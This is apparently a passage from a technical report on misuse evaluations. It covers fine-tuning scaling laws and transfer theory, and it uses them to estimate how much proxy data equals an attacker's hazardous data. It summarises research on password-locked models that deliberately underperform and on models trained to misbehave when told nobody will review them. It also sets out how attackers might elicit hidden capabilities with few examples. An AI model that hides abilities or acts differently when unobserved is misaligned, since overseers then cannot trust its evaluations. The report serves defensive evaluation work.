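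The units of f are harder to settle. The list of runs gives 10 to 1,100 tokens, but much of the text refers to "data points". Barnett seems to treat these as tokens in his estimate of the total compute, since that reading implies a plausible 13 or so passes over each dataset. But he trained on sequences of up to 256 tokens in batches of ten, which would be odd for a dataset of ten tokens, so each data point may be a whole passage. The choice of unit doesn't affect the exchange rate derived below, because changing it multiplies A and G by the same factor.

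#### The cat genome

The genome had the second smallest gap of the five, although Barnett expected a large one because DNA is so unlike the Pile. He attributes this to the genome's high floor. There is little to learn from a nearly random sequence beyond its general pattern, so pretraining can leave little unlearned. A dataset of random digits would probably have a tiny gap for the same reason.

This seems right, so G alone is a poor measure of how far apart two domains are. G is an amount of loss, so it depends on how much there was to learn. Dividing it by the whole coefficient at an early checkpoint removes much of this effect. At 1,000 steps, G makes up 64% of the coefficient for the genome, 58% for the encyclopedia, 36% for the textbook, 18% for the emails and 9% for the mathematics papers. On this measure the genome is the most distant of the five, as Barnett had expected.

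The gap is clearly above zero even for the emails, which were part of the pretraining data. Some of G must therefore come from something other than distance, perhaps the model's limited size. Barnett tested only one size, but he suggests larger models may have smaller gaps, as Mikami and colleagues found with images.

The exponent α varied much less across the five datasets than the other constants, and G varied the most. If that pattern held more widely, an evaluator might reasonably use a value of α from another domain but would still have to estimate G and β for her own.

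### From the formula to a data multiplier

The formula can express pretraining as an equivalent amount of fine-tuning data. Suppose one checkpoint has p₁ steps of pretraining and another has more, p₂. Fine-tune the second on f₁ tokens. The first will need some larger amount, f₂, to reach the same loss:

(G + A · p₂^(−α)) · f₁^(−β) + E = (G + A · p₁^(−α)) · f₂^(−β) + E

The floor cancels, and rearranging gives

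f₂ / f₁ = [ (G + A · p₁^(−α)) / (G + A · p₂^(−α)) ]^(1/β)

The effective data multiplier of the previous section compares a pretrained model with one trained from scratch. In Barnett's exact version of the formula, p is one more than the number of steps, so a model with no pretraining has p₁ = 1, and the multiplier is

f₂ / f₁ = [ (G + A) / (G + A · p^(−α)) ]^(1/β)

Barnett sets up the same comparison, but the solution he prints doesn't follow from the equation above it. The fraction is upside down, and A and G are swapped in the part containing p. With the encyclopedia's constants, his printed version makes the fully pretrained model equivalent to an unpretrained one with 0.93 times as much data, as if pretraining had done slight harm. The error affects none of his other results, because he then uses the loss formula directly.

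#### Three laws, three predictions

The right-hand side does not include the amount of fine-tuning data, so under this formula extra pretraining multiplies ten tokens and a million tokens by the same factor. Under the 2021 law, the multiplier shrinks as fine-tuning data grows, but an additive law predicts that it grows with f, because the less pretrained model has an error that fine-tuning cannot remove. Beyond some point, no amount of fine-tuning data would let that model match the more pretrained one.

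The choice of law matters a great deal for extrapolation. Suppose an evaluator measures the multiplier on 1,000 tokens of target data and wants to estimate it for an attacker with a million. It would be the same under the multiplicative law, but could be almost 300 times smaller under the 2021 law with its constants for text pretraining.

On a log-log plot of reducible loss against fine-tuning data, the multiplicative law gives parallel lines for different amounts of pretraining. Under the 2021 law, a pretrained model's line starts lower but is flatter, so the from-scratch line gradually catches up. Mikami and colleagues saw parallel lines. Liew and Kato's more recent experiments on two-stage training fit the 2021 law better, since more first-stage data flattened the second-stage curve.

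Barnett's results don't settle the question. He chose a formula by fitting each candidate to the smaller runs and testing how well it predicted the larger ones. All five candidates he reports for the encyclopedia are multiplicative, with a β that does not depend on pretraining. His largest dataset was only 1,100 tokens (or passages), compared with 100,000 tokens for the smallest dataset in the 2021 experiments. A model may learn mainly format and style from so little text and need much more to learn facts.

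*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) does compare the two forms. It fits a separate law to each of the Pile's domains and finds that a multiplicative law describes fine-tuning loss better than an additive one. However, its law multiplies fine-tuning data by model size, so the result supports the multiplicative form only indirectly here.

### Why data equivalents are so fragile

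The table below applies the multiplier to an increase in pretraining from 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) to 143,000 steps (300 billion). Barnett measured both checkpoints. The last column repeats the calculation with β at the lower and then the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Fine-tuning data | Coefficient, 1,000 steps | Coefficient, 143,000 steps | Multiplier | Multiplier at the ends of β's interval |
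|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 4.41 | 2.62 | 69 | 227 to 31 |
| Mathematics papers | 1.88 | 0.21 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10¹³ |
| Statistics textbook | 3.64 | 1.41 | 1,900 | 62,000 to 610 |
| Enron emails | 3.26 | 0.72 | 13,000 | 350,000 to 5,200 |
| House cat genome | 0.85 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 18 to 4.8 |

For the encyclopedia, the extra pretraining has about the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 69. The fully pretrained model with 10 tokens and the early checkpoint with 690 tokens both reach a loss of about 2.51. These amounts are within the range that Barnett measured, but to match the fully pretrained model with 100 tokens, the early checkpoint would need 6,900, which is far outside that range.

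The fit for the mathematics papers shows that fine-tuning on small amounts of mathematics barely helps, so an enormous amount would be needed to make up for any difference in pretraining. The resulting figure is absurd if taken literally, because it implies that the early checkpoint would need far more mathematics than has ever been written to match what the final model learns from ten tokens.

The cause is the exponent 1/β. Pretraining reduced the encyclopedia coefficient by a factor of 1.68, and raising 1.68 to the power 1/0.123, or about 8, gives 69. For mathematics the power is about 17. Any error in the ratio of the coefficients is raised to the same power, so a ratio that is 10% too high makes the multiplier about 2.2 times too high for the encyclopedia and about 5 times too high for mathematics.

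The ranges in the table are not proper confidence intervals. Barnett estimated all five constants together, and a different β would normally come with a different A, G and E, so a true interval could be narrower or wider. But β is hard to estimate precisely, especially because its estimate depends on the floor, E. If the floor is lower, more of the loss is reducible, the curve looks flatter on logarithmic axes, and β comes out smaller. For the encyclopedia, the 95% interval for E runs from 0.05 to 0.81, and leaving E out of the formula barely changed how well it predicted the larger runs.

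Small values of β may be common. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) varied pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data across several image datasets and found that fine-tuning data had the weakest effect of the three.

Much of this instability comes from the choice of unit. On the encyclopedia curve, having 227 times as much data instead of 69 times would lower the reducible loss by only about 14%. An evaluator who only wants to predict a loss can therefore work in loss throughout. She needs the data equivalent to compare the value of proxy training with the amount of hazardous material an attacker could realistically collect. Even with a fit as good as Barnett's, she should expect that estimate to be off by a factor of several in either direction.

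#### The missing baseline

Barnett's fit can't support a baseline with no pretraining, which Hernandez and colleagues used. With no pretraining and no fine-tuning, the formula gives a loss of A + G + E, which is about 288 for the encyclopedia. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8. The multiplier calculated from the no-pretraining baseline, about 4 × 10¹⁶, is therefore meaningless.

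The image fit has the same defect. If p is again one more than the amount of pretraining data, the formula predicts an error rate of about 240% for an unpretrained network fine-tuned on 2% of ImageNet.

Neither fit was meant to describe that case. Barnett's first checkpoint already had 256 steps of pretraining, and A is fitted to the checkpoints from there on. Loss falls very quickly at the start of training, and a power law fitted to the later part doesn't capture that early drop. The formula is only useful for comparing measured checkpoints with each other, and the result depends heavily on which one is the baseline. Starting the encyclopedia comparison at 256 steps instead of 1,000 raises the multiplier from 69 to about 5,400.

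### Exchange rates at the margin

Researchers in materials science have used the same formula to ask how many computer simulations are worth one laboratory experiment. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, pretrained small neural networks on simulated properties of polymers and fine-tuned them on measured ones. For density, they obtained

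error = (0.0192 + 0.338 · n^(−0.265)) · m^(−0.239) + 0.0535

where n is the number of simulations and m the number of experiments. They then calculated how much one more simulation and one more experiment would each reduce the error. With about 71,000 simulations and 601 experiments, one experiment was worth 221 simulations.

This marginal rate holds only at that point. At 1,000 simulations, the same formula gives a rate of about 2 simulations per experiment. The rate rises without limit as simulations accumulate, because each additional one contributes less while the transfer gap stays the same. To say how many tokens of proxy data one token of target data is worth, one would need to specify how much of each the model has already seen.

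Whether the formula applies also depends on the order of training. In a second experiment, Minami and colleagues trained a network on simulated and measured data at the same time, to predict how well polymers mix with solvents. More data of either kind made the other kind more valuable, whereas the formula predicts it should become less valuable. They concluded that the formula did not apply and estimated the exchange rate directly from the measured errors. An attacker's training run that mixed hazardous and harmless material would resemble this second experiment more than the first.

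### What an average gap can hide

A single value of G describes the average over a whole test set. In another experiment, Minami and colleagues pretrained a network to predict how well inorganic materials conduct heat, then fine-tuned it to predict how well they conduct electricity. In metals, the two properties are closely linked because the same electrons carry both heat and electricity. More heat-conduction data kept improving the predictions for the materials that best fitted this relationship, but made no difference for those that deviated from it most. The average curve showed neither pattern and levelled off at about 4,000 materials.

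A hazardous domain could be similarly uneven. Proxy data on ordinary laboratory technique might lower the average loss on a set of dangerous protocols, making the fitted gap look small, while doing little or nothing for the few steps that make the protocols dangerous.

Extra source data often has no detectable benefit. Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, tried every combination of 43 simulated and 61 measured properties of polymers. They found notable scaling in 635 of the 2,623 pairs, or 24%. In fewer than 7%, pretraining clearly made the predictions worse. Pretraining helped in all 13 tasks where the simulated and measured properties were the same. Some of the failures may be due to a shortage of data, since a few of the properties had only a few dozen measurements. Still,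 most pairs showed no clear scaling, even though all the properties were of the same class of material.

### Which constants an evaluator can measure

Suppose now that p stands for proxy data and f for target data. Barnett adds a fourth requirement to the original three, which is that with no fine-tuning data at all the loss should be

L = A · p^(−α) + G + E

This is the situation of an evaluator who has some hazardous text to test on but none that she is willing to train on. She can train the model on increasing amounts of proxy data, measure its loss on the hazardous text each time, and fit A and α. She can also estimate the level at which the loss flattens out, which is G + E. (This assumes that the formula holds with no target data, which Barnett's runs don't test.)

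She can't divide that level into its two parts, G and E. With the encyclopedia's constants, the loss would flatten at about 3.1, of which target data could eventually remove 2.6. If G were zero and E were 3.1, her measurements would be the same, but target data could remove none of that loss. She would also learn nothing about β, which determines how quickly an attacker's data would reduce the loss.

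To estimate G and β, she would have to fine-tune on several different amounts of real target data. This would take very little compute. Barnett's 750 runs together took less than a millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 70B, an open model released in 2024. Some of his datasets were also very small, so a few harmless or heavily controlled excerpts might be enough for a rough fit, though only over the range of sizes those excerpts cover.

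## Pre-learned data and the shape of fine-tuning curves

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* that fine-tuning curves can be much flatter on small datasets than on larger ones. Extending a curve measured on a few small datasets can therefore mislead an evaluator, because both the extension and the transfer-gap formula assume that the curve's shape stays the same.

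### A flat phase and a steeper one

Lin and colleagues wanted a low-compute way to choose which model to fine-tune for a given task. They fine-tuned 30 open models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on English–Chinese translation, summarisation, and FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. They used datasets of 200 to 1,638,400 examples, each size double the last, and drew three random samples at each size. They also searched for good learning rates and batch sizes, so poor training settings probably don't explain the shape of the curves.

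Lin and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data lowered a model's loss slowly while the loss was still high. They call this the pre-power phase. In the power phase that followed, the curve was steeper and almost straight on logarithmic axes. Models needed more data to reach the power phase on harder tasks, and stronger models needed less. Lin and colleagues think Hernandez and colleagues didn't see the pre-power phase in 2021 because even the smallest dataset in that study was too large to show it.

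An ordinary power law can't bend this way. The version that Lin and colleagues tested is

L = (B / D^β + E)^α

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other constants are positive. On logarithmic axes its slope is

−αβ / (1 + (E/B) · D^β)

The denominator grows with D, so the curve is steepest at the start and can only get flatter. Changing the constants doesn't help. Lin and colleagues therefore added a term, the pre-learned data size D_l, to get what they call the Rectified Scaling Law:

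L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l stands for what the model already knows of the task before fine-tuning. With no fine-tuning data the loss is B / D_l + E, which is finite. The slope of the reducible loss is now

−β · D^β / (D_l + D^β)

When D^β is much smaller than D_l, new examples barely change the denominator, so the slope is close to zero. When D^β is much larger, the slope approaches −β, as in an ordinary power law. If the floor is left in, the curve flattens again near E.

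Both laws have four constants to fit, but the rectified law had an average error of 0.007 across models and tasks, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary law. Lin and colleagues fitted the curves on a logarithmic scale, so these errors are roughly 0.7% and 3.6% of the loss. Because the errors come from fitting curves already measured, the rectified law's low error is good evidence for its shape but weaker evidence that it can forecast.

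#### What D_l measures

D_l is added to D^β, so it has the same units as D^β and is not a number of examples, as its name suggests. The equivalent number of examples is D_l^(1/β). If D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, this is 100², or 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning on D_l^(1/β) examples halves the reducible loss from its starting value, because it doubles the denominator from D_l to 2D_l.

The conversion has the same weakness as the data multipliers in the previous section, because it raises any error in D_l to the power 1/β. It also doesn't mean that the model behaves as if it had already seen 10,000 examples and each new one added to that total. If it did, the denominator would be (10,000 + D)^0.5, and the first 1,000 examples would lower the reducible loss by about 5%, rather than the 24% predicted by the rectified law.

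A large fitted D_l doesn't prove that a model knows a lot about the domain. For a given starting loss, floor and β, a larger D_l makes the flat phase last longer. If D_l measured only prior knowledge, the flat phase should be longer for stronger models and on easier tasks, but Lin and colleagues observed the opposite. This doesn't contradict the law, because the other constants also differ between models and tasks.

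### What a small pilot run misses

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model with D_l = 100 and β = 0.5 on 100 and then 1,000 examples. She draws a straight line through the two results on logarithmic axes and extends it to a million. To keep the comparison simple, suppose she also knows the floor exactly. The table gives the reducible loss as a percentage of its value before fine-tuning:

| Examples | Rectified law | Straight line through the pilot |
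|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 100 | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 24% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 44% |

The line predicts that a million examples will reduce the loss to about 58% of its value at 1,000 examples, but under the law it falls to about 12%. An attacker would actually need only about 16,000 examples to reach the loss that the line predicts for a million.

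The invented constants affect the size of this error but not its direction. Under the rectified law, the reducible loss always falls more steeply later on, so a straight line through early results always understates the gains from more data. Understating these gains is dangerous in an inability argument because it makes an attacker's large dataset look less useful than it would be.

The same effect may partly explain the low values of β in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, whose datasets were all very small. In the invented example, the slope between 100 and 1,000 examples is only 0.08, even though β is 0.5. If some of Barnett's runs were in a flat phase, his exponents are too low for larger datasets, and the data multipliers calculated from them are much too high.

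Fitting the rectified law to the pilot doesn't fully solve the problem, because results from the flat phase contain little information about how steep the curve will become. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of using 1/512 of a dataset to predict how well models would do after fine-tuning on all of it. Predictions from the rectified law had an average correlation of 0.59 with the true results, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary law.

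Lin and colleagues' own method did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.66. It starts with the largest sample the experimenter can train on and repeatedly halves it until a result falls clearly off a straight line through the earlier ones. It treats that result as part of the flat phase, discards it and extrapolates from the rest. With an eighth of the data, the correlation was at least 0.91 on all three tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse when every available result is in the flat phase, which could easily happen to a misuse evaluator with a handful of examples.

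Performance before fine-tuning was an even poorer guide. Its correlation with the final result was 0.07 for translation, −0.11 for FLAN and −0.49 for summarisation, where models that scored better before fine-tuning tended to score worse after it. One model with 124 million parameters did poorly on small samples and then overtook models that had looked better. So an evaluator who tests several open-weight models and fine-tunes only the one that scores best may well pick the wrong one.

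Lin and colleagues also noticed that almost all their models had reached the steeper phase by the time their loss fell below 2.2. A loss still above 2.2 could therefore be a rough sign that a pilot has stopped too early. However, loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so this threshold may not hold for other models.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

The smallest dataset in these experiments had 200 examples, so the curves don't cover the first few examples, where performance can jump suddenly. This can happen when a pretrained model is already able to do a task but answers poorly because nothing in the prompt leads it to use the skill. After the jump, more data adds little. A model that lacks the skill has to learn it from the data and improves slowly.

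This is hard to study in natural cases because researchers seldom know for certain what a model could do if properly elicited. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid skills on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

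A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a model's ability to write code, solve mathematics problems or find mistakes in code, and 512 demonstrations were little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution contains more information than the letter of a correct answer and is harder to memorise.

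Fine-tuning may have hidden these skills only superficially. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small, 18-million-parameter models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Some models had the password built in from the start of training, and others had it added later. Unlocking the first group took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of examples.

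But hidden skills that arise naturally may be harder to bring out. The researchers had trained their models specifically to do the hidden tasks well, which probably made the skills easier to reach. It is fairly clear that natural cases exist, since *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release.

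#### Demonstrations from elsewhere

Evaluators with proxy data need to know whether examples from one domain bring out skills in another. On the mathematics problems, 512 demonstrations from one category or difficulty level worked about as well as demonstrations from the full range. When a model's coding and mathematics skills were both locked, demonstrations of either skill also helped with the other. On MMLU, success varied by subject.

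In all these cases the demonstrations came from a domain where the model had been trained to hide its ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a domain where the model had not been trained to do so, fine-tuning was not very effective. If training has made a model underperform specifically on hazardous tasks, fine-tuning it on proxy data from harmless tasks, where it already does its best, may therefore fail to recover the hidden ability.

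A learning curve can also flatten because the demonstrations are poor, even when the model is capable of more. When the locked models were trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, they outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden level, and adding more such answers didn't close the gap. An evaluator who sees only the flat curve might conclude that the model has reached its limit.

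Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and code criticism. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model started out so weak that it rarely gave a correct answer to reinforce.

### Measuring the difference in bits

Two models can start with the same score, finish with the same score and still have learned very different amounts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training data. For n examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

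EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses use base-2 logarithms, EDL is in bits. On a plot of loss against examples seen, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at L_test.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and both end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. The first has the skill already, and its loss drops to 0.5 after ten examples and stays there. The second lacks the skill, and its loss falls steadily throughout. Stopping the training at different points gives:

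| Examples | EDL, skill latent (bits) | Per example | EDL, skill absent (bits) | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | 750 | 0.75 |

After 1,000 examples, the second model has absorbed 50 times as much information to reach the same loss. Both models also show the patterns that Donoway and colleagues expect. In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. In teaching, it rises for a time.

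By this test, the flat phase in the Rectified Scaling Law looks like teaching. If the loss on each new example followed the invented curve with D_l = 100, EDL per example would rise until about 25,000 examples and then fall. So a slow start is a reason to suspect that the model is still acquiring the parts of the skill.

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with the coupon collector's problem. If a task needs n separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about n log n examples to see them all. For 100 concepts, the average is about 520 examples. Until then, the model keeps failing on the concepts it hasn't seen. Elicitation is more like choosing among methods the model already has, so one well-chosen example may be enough to determine which to use.

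A model that lacks a skill may still learn the expected answer format from a few examples, which looks like a small burst of elicitation at the start of the curve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their measure also depends on the training method, and they have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet cover evaluations that use reinforcement learning.

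#### The experiments

Donoway and colleagues preview results on arithmetic and reasoning from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. When they randomly shuffled the labels, EDL per token dropped to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that in some cases a single example was enough.

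In another of the previewed experiments, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An attacker could similarly teach a model the general skills of a field from harmless public material, and then need much less hazardous material than someone starting with the original model.

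A third result is that a LoRA adapter can be too small to capture everything a model could learn from the data. Many evaluators save memory by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight in elicitation, and above 1 bit per trained weight in teaching. An evaluator who uses an adapter may therefore see gains level off even though an attacker who trains every weight would continue to improve the model.

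Researchers have also tried to distinguish abilities a model already had from newly learned ones by how many weights need to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, by Donoway and others (2025), reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Changes to so few weights can't hold much new knowledge, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

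Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a test for hidden behaviours. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning only 5% of the weights on examples of the misbehaviour did distinguish them, because the models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more widely. The difference disappeared when the researchers trained far fewer weights or all of them.

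Kane and colleagues also tested seven more models, built by other researchers, and the result is encouraging for proxy data. They fine-tuned each model on behaviour related to its hidden behaviour but different from it. For example, they trained a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation on answers urging the rapid release of powerful AI. The test still separated the models from the one they were built on. But every model in these experiments could produce the behaviour, and they differed only in how readily they did so. The experiments therefore did not test whether a related dataset can reveal a hidden ability rather than a tendency.

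#### A difference of degree

Elicitation and teaching are best treated as two ends of a scale. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures a task's difficulty for a model by the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a target score. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for pretrained models to do well at mathematics, translation and following instructions. Pretrained models could also reach other high scores, but only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After further training by the developer, a program of less than a kilobyte could be enough.

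A capability can be present in a pretrained model and still take a lot of fine-tuning data to bring out. The amount also depends on the target score. A model might reach a moderate score after ten examples because it already knows the standard methods, but need thousands more to pass the threshold that concerns the evaluator.

### Which regime the proxy and the target are in

A proxy curve is a poor guide to what hazardous data would add when the model already has the proxy skill but lacks the target knowledge. The model's proxy score jumps after a few examples and then levels off. Because the gains have tailed off, the evaluator has finished by the standard of Goemans and colleagues. But an attacker with hazardous data would be teaching the model something new, and would continue to gain long after the evaluator's curve went flat. It is quite plausible for a model to have the proxy skill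 without the target knowledge, because general textbooks and exercises are common in pretraining data, while the hazardous details may be secret or the developer may have filtered them out.

A proxy's fine-tuning curve can also greatly overstate how much data an attacker needs. This can happen when an evaluator writes new proxy material to be sure that it is harmless, such as exercises about an invented organism. The model cannot have seen this material before, so it would learn it slowly. But if the real hazardous material was on the public web, the model may have learned much of it in pretraining, and an attacker might elicit it with a few examples.

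Even if the model is being taught in both domains, the curves can steepen at different dataset sizes. Lin and colleagues saw this across tasks with the same model. If the proxy task is easier than the target, its curve would steepen sooner, so at a given number of examples the evaluator could be measuring the steep part of the proxy curve while the attacker was still on the flat part of the target curve. If the proxy is harder, the attacker would reach the steep part first.

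The evaluator can find out which regime her proxy is in by calculating EDL from her own training records. She can't find out the target's regime by testing the model on hazardous questions before fine-tuning because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores. She needs to train on at least a few target examples. In the password experiments, one to four full demonstrations were usually enough to show that a skill was there, far fewer than she would need to fit a learning curve.

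A clear jump on such a small sample would show that an attacker needs very little data. The absence of a jump is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, or the demonstrations may be poor or too short to contain much information, as single-letter answers are. If the model does lack the knowledge, a few examples can't show how fast it would learn from thousands.

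## What learning theory says source data is worth

The formulas so far describe particular experiments, and their constants apply only to the domains measured. Learning theory instead starts from assumptions about two domains and proves how well any learner could do. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) used this approach in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* to work out how many target examples a given amount of source data can replace. Source data comes from a domain other than the target. In a misuse assessment, it would be the proxy data.

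### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a learner that sorts inputs into two classes by choosing a rule, h, from a fixed family of rules. A rule's excess error is how much more often it is wrong than the best rule in the family. Let e_S(h) be its excess error on the source and e_T(h) its excess error on the target. The transfer exponent, ρ, is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

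e_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · e_S(h)

for every rule in the family. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a rule with an excess error of 1% on the source may have one of up to 10% on the target. To guarantee 1% on the target, the learner would have to get down to 0.01% on the source.

Suppose the learner has n source examples and m target examples. The best guarantee that any learner can offer, for the least favourable pair of domains with a given ρ, is

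excess target error ≈ min{ (d/n)^(1/((2 − ν_S)ρ)), (d/m)^(1/(2 − ν_T)) }

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. The numbers ν_S and ν_T run from 0 to 1 and describe how clean the labels are in each domain, with 1 the cleanest.

If the labels are equally clean in both domains, n source examples give the same guarantee as about n^(1/ρ) target examples. In a follow-up paper, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) describe n^(1/ρ) as the effective data size that the source contributes. A million source examples are equivalent to about a thousand target examples at ρ = 2 and about a hundred at ρ = 3. Doubling the equivalent amount of target data takes four times as much source data at ρ = 2 and eight times at ρ = 3.

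The guarantee for both datasets together is roughly the same as the guarantee for n^(1/ρ) + m target examples. This sum has the same form as the 2021 definition of total effective data, with n^(1/ρ) in place of D_T. But n^(1/ρ) doesn't depend on m, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found that D_T grew with the amount of fine-tuning data.

Because the two amounts add, a learner who ignored the less useful dataset would lose at most a constant factor. With a million source examples at ρ = 2, an attacker who adds 500 target examples goes from the equivalent of 1,000 target examples to 1,500. If he adds 100,000 instead, the source data hardly matters.

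These figures show how the value of source data grows, but they aren't literal counts, because the constants are unknown and the guarantee is informative only if n or m is large compared with d. For a neural network with billions of weights, d is far larger than any fine-tuning dataset. For language models, ρ is therefore a useful way to think about the exchange rate, but the theorem can't be used to calculate it.

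#### Label noise

Label quality also changes the exchange rate. In general, the exponent on n is (2 − ν_T) / ((2 − ν_S)ρ), so even at ρ = 1 it ranges from 1/2, when the source is noisy and the target is clean, to 2, when the source is clean and the target is noisy.

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, studied label noise separately. In their setting both domains have the same inputs, and the more likely label for each input is also the same, but the source labels may be closer to coin flips. If the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by x in the target, it exceeds one half by at least a constant times x^γ in the source. They found that n source examples are then worth about

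n^((2s + k) / (2γs + k))

target examples, where k is the number of input features and s, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary. With γ = 2 and s = 1, a million source examples are worth about 10,000 target examples if there are two features, and about 140,000 if there are ten. The same loss of label quality costs less with more features, probably because the learner then needs most of its data just to cover the range of possible inputs.

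### Learning a cut-off on a line

Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate ρ with a simple task in which the learner has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes. The learner's error is the share of inputs that fall between its guess and the true point.

If the target inputs are spread evenly around the cut-off, the nearest of m target examples will be about 1/m away from it, so the error will also be about 1/m. If the source inputs become rarer towards the cut-off, so that the share within a distance t of it is proportional to t², the nearest of n source examples will be about 1/√n away. A million source examples then locate the cut-off about as precisely as a thousand target examples, which corresponds to ρ = 2. Proxy data would behave like this if it rarely included the borderline cases that matter most in the hazardous task.

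Transfer in the other direction is much better. Evenly spread examples are plentiful near the cut-off, so training on them achieves the full rate on the source domain, with an exponent of 1. An evaluator who measured how well one harmless domain transfers to another couldn't assume the same result in reverse. A symmetric measure of the distance between two datasets can't substitute for ρ, because it gives the same number in both directions.

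Measures of distance between domains can also make source data look less useful than it is. Suppose the target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the cut-off is at 0.5. Half of the source examples fall in the target's range, so a source example is worth about half a target example and ρ is 1. But two standard measures of the difference between domains both equal 1/4, which suggests that a learner using source data alone might never get its error below 25%. In a more extreme example, the two domains have no inputs in common. The source inputs lie on one sphere, the target inputs lie on a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre, and each rule divides space with a flat surface through that centre. A source example is then worth exactly as much as a target example.

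An exponent ρ below 1 means that source data is worth more than target data, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. At ρ = 1/2, a thousand source examples would be worth a million target examples. In the cut-off task, super-transfer happens when the source inputs are concentrated around the cut-off. Cleaner labels can have a similar effect. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of controlled laboratory data used in place of noisy real-world data.

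This could easily happen with proxy data. A set of carefully written textbook problems might teach a model more per example than an attacker's disorganised notes would. In that case, an evaluator who assumed a token of hazardous data was worth at least as much as a token of proxy data would overestimate the attacker's gain.

### A floor that source data cannot lower

All of this assumes that the same rule is best in both domains. If the best rules differ, a learner with only source data will approach the source's best rule, which makes more mistakes on the target than the target's own best rule does. Under the original definition ρ is then infinite. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore redefine it by comparing each rule on the target with the source's best rule. The guarantee from source data becomes

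excess target error ≤ F + C · (d/n)^(1/((2 − ν_S)ρ))

where F is the excess error of the source's best rule on the target. More source data shrinks the second term but leaves F unchanged. The floor F corresponds roughly to the transfer gap, G, for a model that has had no target data. With enough target data, a learner can get below F by relying on that data instead.

With a large ρ, source data can reach the same result as target data but needs more examples, whereas with a floor, no amount of source data can reach the level that an attacker with target data could. The two cases can look almost the same on a short learning curve. The table compares two invented curves for models trained only on source data. The first is n^(−1/4), which has no floor, and the second is 0.064 + 3.6 · n^(−1/2), which has a floor of 0.064.

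| Source examples | Excess target error, slow but no floor | Excess target error, faster with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 3,000 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 0.064 |

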